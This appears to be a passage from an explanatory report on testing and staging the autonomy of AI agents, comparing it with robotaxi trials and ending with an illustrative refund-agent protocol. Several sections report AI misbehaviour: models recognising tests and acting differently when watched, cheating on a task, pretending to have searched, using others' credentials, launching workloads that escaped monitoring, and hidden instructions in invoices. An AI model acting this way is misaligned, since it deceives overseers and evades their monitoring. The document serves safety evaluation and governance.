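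If an operator notices only half of all mishaps, the true rate is twice the recorded one. The operator can sometimes estimate the share it misses by comparing two ways of finding mishaps. Suppose a monitor catches 40 mishaps and customers report 20, including 10 that the monitor also caught. The monitor found half of what the customers found, so it probably catches about half overall. That suggests 80 mishaps in total, of which the operator knows about 50. This works only if the two methods miss different things. Both may miss a falsified figure buried in a spreadsheet, for example, and the estimate will then be too low.

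### Runs fail independently

Robotaxis that run the same software share its faults, but they don't always fail together because they meet different situations at different times. A storm or power cut can affect many cars at once, as the San Francisco power cut did, but on most days the cars have thousands of fairly separate encounters.

Copies of an agent often have more in common. They may run the same model with the same instructions, read the same popular web page and call the same outside service. If one copy follows an injection on that page, others probably will too, though perhaps not all, because a model's output can vary randomly. The same attack can also work on different models. In the competition, attacks that worked on the most resistant models also worked on other models in 44% to 81% of cases, but attacks on the weakest models rarely worked on stronger ones.

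Agents can also affect one another directly. Engadget reports that OpenAI's agents shared ways of breaking into systems on a message board, and Mediafax reports that models in training used a shared software store to pass notes between separate runs. OpenAI acknowledged that such communication can undermine the assumption that training and test examples are independent. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Stanford researcher Anka Reuel explains that moving from a single model to a full system adds sources of variation to test results, and moving to several agents adds more.

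### What 10,000 clean tasks are worth

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 agent tasks and observes no mishap. By the 3/n rule, the 95% upper bound on the mishap rate is 3 ÷ 10,000, or 0.03%. This bound assumes that the tasks were independent and that somebody would have noticed any mishap.

Now suppose the tasks fall into 100 groups of 100, perhaps because each group used the same website on the same day. Within a group, mishaps have a correlation of 0.1. When mishaps are rare, this means that if one task has a mishap, each of the other 99 has about a 10% chance of having one as well. One mishap therefore comes with 9.9 others on average, making a cluster of 10.9. Statisticians divide the number of tasks by this figure to get an effective number of independent tasks:

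10,000 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.1) = 10,000 ÷ 10.9 ≈ 917

The bound becomes 3 ÷ 917, or about 0.33%. If the developer notices only half of all mishaps, it doubles to about 0.65%.

| Assumptions | Effective number of tasks | 95% bound on the mishap rate | Mishaps per million tasks at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, all mishaps noticed | 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| Groups of 100, correlation 0.1 | 917 | 0.33% | 3,300 |
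| The same groups, half of mishaps noticed | 917 | 0.65% | 6,500 |

The developer would need about 218,000 clean tasks, in groups of the same size, to bring the last bound back down to 0.03%.

This correction is approximate because the formula comes from the uncertainty of an average, and a correlation of 0.1 can arise in different ways. The bound of 0.33% fits a pessimistic pattern in which most groups have no mishaps and a few have about 11 each. If risk varies more smoothly between groups (following a beta distribution), the bound is about 0.13%. The correlation is also hard to estimate from a trial without mishaps, so the developer has to justify it with other evidence, such as how often copies make the same harmless mistake.

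The size of the groups matters as much as the correlation. If all 10,000 tasks belonged to one group, because a single flaw in the model could affect any of them, the effective number of tasks would be about ten. Running a million more tasks in that group would not raise it above ten, so more tasks help most when they add variety.

### The system stays fixed

Frequent software updates already weaken the trial evidence for robotaxis, but the company decides when to install them and knows which version each car is running. Agents have more components that can change. Zhu and Cai argue that a test result applies to a particular combination of the model, the software around it, the environment and the person or institution that delegates the task. The surrounding software includes the agent's instructions, memory, tools and permissions. Changing the commands available to an agent can change its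 results even if the model stays the same.

A customer can therefore create an untested system in a minute by connecting the agent to an email account. The developer of an outside service can do the same by changing what its software returns to the agent. Neither has to tell the people running the trial.

Models are also updated often. OpenAI released four models in its GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026, about one every two months. Williams and colleagues measured how often each one misbehaved in ordinary ChatGPT use. For the typical type of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during a single model's time in service than between one model and the next. Changes in users' requests, OpenAI's instructions to the model and other adjustments may have contributed. An unchanged version number therefore does not reliably show that the system has stayed the same.

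Large changes between models also happen. OpenAI accepts in *How we measure alignment* that evidence which justified confidence in one generation may not be enough for the next. A developer could still give old results partial credit, as an assessor can with a robotaxi's old miles, but it would need a reason to believe that the new model is no worse.

### The system behaves the same when watched

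A robotaxi's software drives the same way on a test day as on any other, unless an engineer has programmed it to drive differently. But AI models can detect the difference between a test and ordinary use even if no one planned for them to.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell tests from real use, using 746 records, of which 413 came from tests. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models in the study each scored higher than the same company's older ones. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, so searching its written reasoning for such mentions gives only a minimum estimate of how often it recognises tests.

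Recognising a test does not always make a model behave better. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how well six OpenAI models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of test runs, compared with 5% to 24% of real ones.

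The models' beliefs about the purpose of the test seem to explain much of the gap. When a model correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because it took the warning for an attack and ignored it. In an experiment Hsu and Arnesen ran to check this, telling a model only that it was being tested did not change its results significantly, but telling it the right or wrong purpose moved them substantially in opposite directions. The tests were only approximately matched to real cases, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction.

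A newer model may behave differently when told that it is being measured. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a researcher writing as peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a task they could cheat on. Adding one line saying that the environment measured agents' behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covered one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds more widely, developers cannot assume that a testing method that worked on one version will work on the next.

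Some evaluators have found such tests insufficient. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines an argument that a Google DeepMind model lacked the abilities needed to scheme. The reviewers objected that DeepMind had not shown that the model was performing as well as it could. They added that behavioural tests cannot give enough assurance for a high-stakes deployment if nobody can inspect the model's internal workings.

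Test awareness is a good reason to run field trials, because a trial can use real tasks. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work. It labeled 99% to 100% of conventional tests as tests, but only 5% of real conversations.

A trial does not remove the problem completely, because an agent may still recognise that somebody is monitoring it. Anthropic warned in its 2026 Risk Report that models may understand their monitoring better than researchers believe, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. Each later stage of a staged trial has less supervision, and that reduction could itself change the agent's behaviour. The OpenAI results are a reason not to assume that the behaviour would get worse, but a clean record under close supervision cannot show whether it would. A monitor that blocks actions also hides what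 the agent would have done next, as a safety driver's takeover does.

### A safe stop exists

Once a robotaxi has parked at the roadside, it no longer poses most of the dangers of a moving car. It may block a fire engine, but it has no trip to finish, and someone can drive it away later.

Pausing an agent stops only its next action. An email it sent stays in the recipient's inbox, anyone who copied a file it published still has the copy, and a password it changed still locks people out. Software it started may keep running. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports several cases in which an OpenAI agent was still monitored but the separate workloads it launched were not.

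Stopping an agent halfway through a task can be worse than letting it finish. Suppose an agent is moving patient records to a new database and deletes each batch from the old one before writing it to the new one. If a monitor pauses the agent between those two steps, that batch is in neither database. Programmers avoid this with transactions, which either complete every step or undo them all, but a database transaction can't undo an email sent to a patient.

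It therefore matters whether somebody can reverse the effect, and how quickly. An operator can restore a deleted file from a backup and can usually refund a mistaken purchase at some cost, but it cannot undo the disclosure of a trade secret to a competitor. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of actions by its customers' agents were irreversible. Long tasks are more likely to include such an action because they contain more actions. If each action independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a task of 100 actions would have a 55% chance of including at least one.

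A robotaxi can't undo a collision either, but a safe stop is always relevant because a moving car is dangerous until it stops. An agent's most dangerous action may take less than a second and be over before a monitor raises an alert. Such actions have to be controlled before they happen, for example by holding outgoing emails for ten minutes or requiring a person to approve them.

### What is easier with agents

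Agents also have advantages as trial subjects. A developer can record every instruction, tool call and response, whereas a car's cameras never capture everything that other people on the road saw or intended. The developer's record can cover all of the agent's own actions, though it may miss their effects elsewhere.

Developers can also copy an agent into a test environment and give it the same task 100 times. If it deletes the wrong folder in three runs, they can change one instruction and run the task another 100 times. Carmakers can't repeat a road trial this exactly, because the pedestrians, traffic and light change.

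Williams and colleagues predicted how models would behave after release by taking real conversations with an older model, removing its last response and having a new model answer instead. Across three GPT-5-series releases and 20 types of misbehaviour, the predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. When the rate of prohibited content changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven for a set of deliberately difficult prompts.

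The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched. The predicted rate for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the large errors came from differences between the replay software and the live service, which engineers can reduce. But for GPT-5.4, the method was no more accurate overall than assuming that rates had not changed since the previous model. It was most useful where rates had changed a lot.

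Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat, because the new model may take actions for which no response exists. The researchers used another model to simulate the missing responses, giving it access to the original files and records of earlier tool calls. They then asked a model to tell real coding sessions from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time when the simulating model had the files and records, almost the same as guessing, and 11.6% of the time without them.

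This method can still miss rare failures. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has only about a 10% chance of including one. OpenAI also uses AI agents to search for ways to make a model misbehave, changing the situation after each attempt. The agents have found models using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records. These searches can reveal rare faults that would take years to appear in ordinary use, but they do not measure how often those faults occur in ordinary use.

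Speed is the most obvious advantage of testing AI agents rather than cars. If a task takes an hour, 1,000 copies of an agent can complete 10,000 tasks in ten hours. In Kalra and Paddock's calculation, a hundred test cars needed 12.5 years of driving to show that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. An agent's developer can repeat much of a trial after each update, but still has to vary the tasks, websites and days, since 1,000 copies running on one afternoon may all meet the same few conditions.

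### A closed company system and the open web

Operators can recover many of the missing conditions by confining the agent. For example, an agent might compare a company's invoices with its purchase orders and draft payments. It can read two databases and write to one, but has no internet access. The database keeps earlier versions of every record, and the bank sends the payments at the end of the day, after an employee has checked the totals. By contrast, another agent uses a browser and a company credit card to find and buy office supplies on the open web.

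| Condition | Invoice agent | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Same operating domain | The company controls the databases and sees new types of invoice arrive | Websites change without notice, and some target agents |
| Confined harm | Mostly the company's own money and records | Could reach anyone with an internet address |
| Noticed mishaps | Accounts that do not balance reveal many errors | A leaked card number may not come to light for weeks |
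| Independent runs | Errors may cluster by supplier | Many copies may visit the same hostile page |
| Fixed system | The company can postpone updates | The model may be fixed, but the websites are not |
| Same behaviour when watched | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Safe stop | Cancel the drafts before the bank sends them | Some orders and messages are already out |

In the Singapore Consensus's companion report on agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) include "least privilege", which means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires, among ten principles for managing agents' risks. This makes the invoice agent's trial more informative as well as safer, because fewer things can go wrong outside the record. They describe practices for systems of several agents as less mature.

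Suppose both agents complete 10,000 clean tasks in groups of 100. The purchasing agent's bound is 0.65% under the earlier assumptions that the correlation is 0.1 and half of all mishaps are noticed. If the invoice agent's correlation is 0.02 and accountants notice 95% of mishaps, its effective number of tasks is about 3,360 and its bound is about 0.09%, or one-seventh of the purchasing agent's. These figures are invented, but a company could investigate each of them for its own system.

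A closed system still needs testing at its edges. Outsiders write the invoices, and an invoice could contain a hidden instruction to change a bank account number. The isolation may also have flaws, as OpenAI discovered during its ExploitGym tests. The invoice agent's record applies only while its limits stay in place. If the company gives it a browser to look up suppliers' addresses, the 10,000 clean tasks are still evidence that it can match invoices, but not of how it would treat a hostile web page.

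## Proposed stages and gates for AI agents

A company that wants to give an agent more freedom has to decide what evidence would justify doing so and what would make it take that freedom back. Several groups have proposed stages for this, often modeled on self-driving cars.

### The self-driving analogy

Cheng and colleagues make the comparison most directly. In their account, carmakers began with adaptive cruise control and lane keeping, which needed the driver's full attention, and then added automatic parking and motorway lane changes. They approached driverless cars only through this gradual process, and public trust grew along the way because people learned what each system could and could not do.

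The proposal has four stages for agents. An assisted agent only makes recommendations, and a collaborative agent shares decisions and work with a person. Under supervised autonomy, the agent works alone in a constrained environment and people review what it did. Under full autonomy, people set the policy and audit the records. Evidence of safety should justify each move to the next stage.

Their history is only partly right. Waymo's driverless cars did not grow out of a driver-assistance product. Google decided to aim for cars that need no driver partly because employees were inattentive in its motorway trial. Google and Waymo did gradually reduce the supervision of a car they had designed to drive itself, starting in a small area. But trust did not grow steadily, as the Uber death in Tempe and the suspension of Cruise's permit show.

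A developer who follows the first version of the history would sell a series of increasingly independent assistants, and its customers would spend years approving requests, soon without reading them. Following the second version, a developer would pick one narrow task, build an agent that can do all of it, and remove supervision as the agent's track record justifies. The evidence from cars favours the second course, though most of it comes from one company.

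Cheng and colleagues also expect agents to progress faster than cars did, because digital feedback is quicker and the physical risks are lower. Quick feedback does help, but an agent that poses little physical risk can still do serious harm, for example by publishing a customer database. In *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026), a later version of the argument, Cheng, Cheng and Siu add an example of an agent that answers customers' emails and waits for approval at set points. They describe it as an illustration, not a deployment or an evaluation. Neither paper sets a numerical threshold for any gate.

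### Levels defined by the user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by what the user does. It illustrates all five with the same agent, tools and request for a research report on the use of generative AI in the United States.

| Level | User's role | How the report gets written |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the work, and the agent suggests searches or summarises a page on request |
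| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the tasks between them, and the user can edit or take over the agent's work |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work but asks for the user's views, and the user can request changes |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is blocked or needs approval for an important action |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can only read the log or switch it off |

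Feng and colleagues argue that developers choose how much autonomy an agent has, and that it need not rise with the agent's ability. For example, an agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has more autonomy than a very capable agent that must consult its user before every action.

This seems to contradict Cheng and colleagues, who write that designers must demonstrate true autonomy rather than simply declare it. Both claims can hold if the developer decides how often the agent must stop and ask, and the evidence shows whether that decision was a good one. With this separation, a company can install a better model without reducing supervision at the same time.

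Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates". A certificate would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment. If any of these changed, the developer would have to renew the certificate, with a faster procedure for minor updates. To find an agent's level, testers would first run it on a set of tasks without help. If it fell short of the required success rate, they would repeat the tasks with more and more help from a user until it reached that rate.

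A weakness of this test is that an agent can need help either because its developer told it to ask or because it is bad at the task, and both would lower its level. The certificate also limits independence without measuring harm. Feng and colleagues note that an agent that needs one simple approval to earn money may be about as risky as one that needs none. Since users of Claude Code approve more than nine in ten permission requests, a Level 4 agent may often be close to Level 5 in practice.

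### Gates for satellite analysis, coding and laboratories

In *Trust Before Autonomy*, Angelidis, Evangelatos and colleagues (2026) propose gates for agents that analyse satellite images after a disaster, for example to map a flood. Rescue teams may follow such a map, so a confident wrong answer is worse than a late one.

The agent first takes a benchmark in which it does every task five times. This is a demanding test of consistency because an agent that is right 90% of the time has only a 59% chance of being right all five times. Some tasks are impossible, for example because cloud covers the flooded area, and the agent should decline them. Accuracy on solvable tasks doesn't guarantee that it will. In one earlier study, Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic has since replaced, was the best at solvable tasks but rejected only 17% of the impossible ones, while OpenAI's o4-mini rejected 90%.

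Next the agent maps past emergencies using the images available at the time, and the testers compare its maps with the ones analysts delivered. It then works in shadow during live emergencies. After that, its maps enter the emergency service's normal quality control. Finally, it may act alone on minor tasks such as screening out cloudy images. An agent that fails a stage goes back to the previous one.

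Replay is the most attractive step because it uses real emergencies without endangering anyone. Its results would be weaker evidence if the model had seen the published maps in training. Angelidis and colleagues reviewed 12 sets of published tests and found that none reported both measures the first gate requires. Therefore, no agent has formally passed even that gate.

Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, propose evidence gates between levels of autonomy for coding agents, from only suggesting code to releasing software unattended. They measure how often an agent finishes without checking its last change, how many of its claims to have completed a task are backed by a check, and the number of leaked passwords. The agent automatically drops a level if a measure crosses its threshold, for instance after a model upgrade.

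Khan and K S took baselines from 45 sessions by one developer. About 23% of the episodes in which the agent edited code ended without a check after the last edit. Of 322 items the agent marked as done after editing, only 42% had a check between the edit and the claim. They propose a target of at least 95% before several agents may build on one another's work.

Their prototype records whether a check ran but not whether it passed. An agent could run a test, fail it, report success and still count as verified. The results also depend heavily on how a check is defined. The first version of their classifier labelled 42% of episodes unverified and the fourth 25%, before correction for its errors. A company could therefore pass a gate by changing the classifier. They have not built the part that would grant or remove autonomy.

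For agents that control laboratory equipment, Zhu and Cai propose starting with recorded or simulated data and then using real equipment with harmless materials and tight limits. The agent next performs restricted procedures under expert supervision, with stop conditions the laboratory registered in advance. Testers then deliberately introduce faults, such as two sensors that disagree, to see whether the system recovers. The agent should work unattended for longer or with more kinds of equipment only after these stages.

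The deliberate faults are a valuable addition because an agent may operate normally for months without encountering a broken sensor. Zhu and Cai also object to rating autonomy on a single scale. One system may plan new experiments but need a person to move the samples, while another runs day and night but only repeats a fixed procedure. Neither is simply more autonomous than the other, and they need different tests.

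| | Satellite analysis | Coding | Laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is measured | Consistency, declining impossible tasks, agreement with analysts | Unchecked edits, unsupported claims, leaked passwords | Ordinary failures, response to faults, recovery |
| Who sets the threshold | The emergency service | The authors suggest some targets | Not specified, but stop conditions come first |
| What sends the agent back | Failing a gate, or any drift in the last stage | A measure crossing its threshold | Stop conditions end a trial, with no rule for demotion |
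| Has anyone tried it? | No | Only the measurement, on one developer's work | No, not as a complete sequence |

None of these designs settles how well an agent must perform to pass. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) reports that there is no widely accepted standard for when an agent has been tested enough, and that acceptable failure rates are decided project by project. This variation is partly unavoidable, since a wrong flood map and a wrong line of code do different amounts of harm, but it also lets a company in a hurry choose a threshold that is easy to meet.

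### What governments and expert groups recommend

The researchers, companies and government institutes that met in Singapore in May 2026 adopted "validated deployment" as one of ten principles for agents. Under this principle, the organisation using an agent should match its release criteria to the agent's autonomy and abilities and to the sensitivity of the work. Outside evaluators should check that the agent meets the criteria in realistic conditions. The principle covers updates and withdrawal as well as the first release, but contains no thresholds.

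Cybersecurity agencies in the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain gave similar advice that spring. Their joint guidance advises organisations to introduce agents incrementally and keep reassessing them (Edwards, 2026, *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security*). According to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, it also recommends limiting agents' access to sensitive data and critical systems.

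On 16 October 2026, CISA, the National Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published ten voluntary practices for responding to incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that the document uses the term "super intelligence" for AI because a recent executive order requires it.

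The practices amount to a gate for restarting after a failure. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the developer should automatically shut down the affected runs and pause similar agents. Before restarting, it should rebuild the system from versions it has verified, confirm that the monitors and shutdown controls work, and show that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. It should also record the risk it is accepting. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that work should resume only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk, and that developers should bring in independent auditors.

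These are sensible conditions, and the practices also include reporting near misses. But the agencies define a "control incident" as one in which nobody, including an attacker, instructed the agent to misbehave, which excludes cases where an agent obeys a malicious email. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga criticises this exclusion and the document's focus on developers. By his count, about half of some 30 incidents disclosed between July and October reached an outside party. His company sells security services, but the criticism is fair. A trial should count failures whether or not someone instructed the agent to misbehave, because the harm to a customer is the same.

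There is less official advice on field trials. NIST held three workshops on monitoring AI after release and recorded repeated calls for guidance on field studies (NIST, 2026). MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST now plans guidance on incidents involving autonomous agents.

Article 60 of the European Union's AI Act sets out a procedure for testing certain high-risk systems in real conditions. It would cover an agent that decides who gets bank loans, but probably not one that handles a shop's refunds. The developer submits a plan to a national authority for approval, and the test can last six months, with one extension of up to six more. The developer must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions, which rules out testing an agent on actions that nobody can undo. Most of the Act's high-risk rules were originally due to start in August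 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the main duties for these systems until as late as December 2027.

### Cost, delay and companies that judge themselves

Staged testing costs money, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their assisted test could need five rounds for one agent. They suggest starting at the level the developer expects. Keeping records costs little by comparison. Khan and K S stored more than five months of one developer's agent activity in 15 megabytes, in a form that reveals tampering, and checked the whole record in a third of a second. Reviewers' time is likely to cost more, since checking 3,000 decisions at two minutes each takes 100 hours.

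The objection about delay is harder to answer, because a useful agent helps nobody until it is deployed, and its developer may replace the model before a long trial ends. The five governments accept some delay in their guidance. TinyFish quotes their advice to plan for "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until testing methods mature. That is right for an agent that can do serious or permanent damage, but a developer can shorten the stages if mistakes are minor and easy to reverse. An agent that sorts a company's own photographs, for example, hardly needs months of trials.

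Angelidis and colleagues respond to the related objection that an agent is less useful if it declines tasks. They argue that declining a request delays work by minutes, whereas a confident wrong map can lead to deaths. They also reject the idea that a human in the loop makes gates unnecessary, because a person can check only what the agent shows them.

The most serious objection is that a company usually sets its own threshold, runs the trial and profits from a pass. Certificates from an outside body would help, but nobody issues them yet. The closest existing alternative is to have outside evaluators work inside the developers. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR employees had access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of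 embedded assessments* that it had agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These four organizations publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

Evaluators already inside the company can notice problems before an incident, which METR could not do in its six-day investigation of the Hugging Face attack. But they still need the company's permission, and they don't examine how each customer uses an agent. A shop or bank using an agent would need its own check, perhaps by the auditors who already examine its accounts.

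### An illustration: an agent that handles refunds

Suppose an online shop wants an agent to decide refund requests and pay the approved ones. The protocol below is an illustration with invented numbers, and nobody has tested it.

The shop first defines two kinds of error. A serious error is paying the wrong person, revealing one customer's details to another, or obeying an instruction hidden in a message. An ordinary error is a wrong amount or a wrong decision, such as refusing a valid refund. The finance department sets the limits, because the team that built the agent wants it to pass.

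| Stage | Exposure | Permissions | Monitor | Stop rule | Promotion rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 3,000 past requests and 300 planted traps | A copy of the order records | Clerks review every disagreement with the original decision | Any attempt to leave the test system | No serious errors, no successful traps and at most 45 ordinary errors |
| Shadow | 3,000 live requests over at least four weeks | Can read orders but not pay or send messages | Clerks decide each case without seeing the agent's draft | Any serious error in a draft | No serious errors and at most 45 ordinary errors |
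| Approval | 3,000 live requests over at least four weeks | Can pay the original card after a clerk approves | A clerk checks each draft, and 60 planted bad drafts test the clerks | Any serious error in a draft, or more than three planted drafts missed | The same limits, counting errors that clerks corrected |
| Limited autonomy | 10,000 refunds, at most 200 a day | Can pay up to $50 alone after a 24-hour hold | Software checks every payment, and clerks check a random 10% during the hold | Any serious error, a monitor failure or more than $5,000 in one day | No serious errors found by 30 days after the last payment |
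| Ordinary service | All requests up to $200 | Can pay up to $200 alone after the same hold | Software checks every payment, clerks check 2%, and new traps arrive monthly | Any serious error, a monitor failure or an unusual daily total | None, and larger refunds always need a clerk |

If the shop finds no serious errors in 3,000 requests, it can be 95% confident that the serious error rate is below 0.1%, provided the requests are independent and the clerks notice every serious error. If it finds 45 ordinary errors, it can be similarly confident that their rate is below 2%. Requests from four weeks are more varied than those from a single busy day, when hundreds of customers might return the same faulty kettle.

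The shop plants bad drafts to check whether clerks are still reading. The payment software recognises these drafts and refuses to pay them, so no money is lost if a clerk approves one. The shop counts the agent's errors before clerks correct them. Otherwise, a careful clerk would make a poor agent look ready.

The 10% sample is the weakest part of the fourth stage. If the agent makes one serious error in every 1,000 refunds, it will make about ten in 10,000, but there is a 37% chance that the 1,000 refunds clerks check will contain none. The software therefore compares every payment with the original order and card. The shop also waits 30 days for complaints, although someone who receives another person's refund may not complain.

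The 24-hour hold gives the shop time to cancel a bad payment, but the shop can't recall a message that reveals a customer's address. The agent therefore sends only fixed messages that contain no personal details beyond the order number. It never gets permission to change a customer's card or browse the web.

When a stop rule applies, software suspends payments at once, without a manager's approval. The agent goes back at least one stage, and the count for that stage starts again. Before restarting, the shop has to find the cause and replay the case to show that the new controls catch it. Even a good agent may go back occasionally. An agent that averages one serious error in 20,000 refunds has a 39% chance of making at least one during the fourth stage.

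If replay takes a week, the whole sequence takes about 20 weeks, and the supplier may release a new model in that time. The shop should keep the old version running while the new one goes through replay and shadow operation. The new model then starts at the approval stage, and customers do not have to wait for refunds while it moves to stages with more autonomy.
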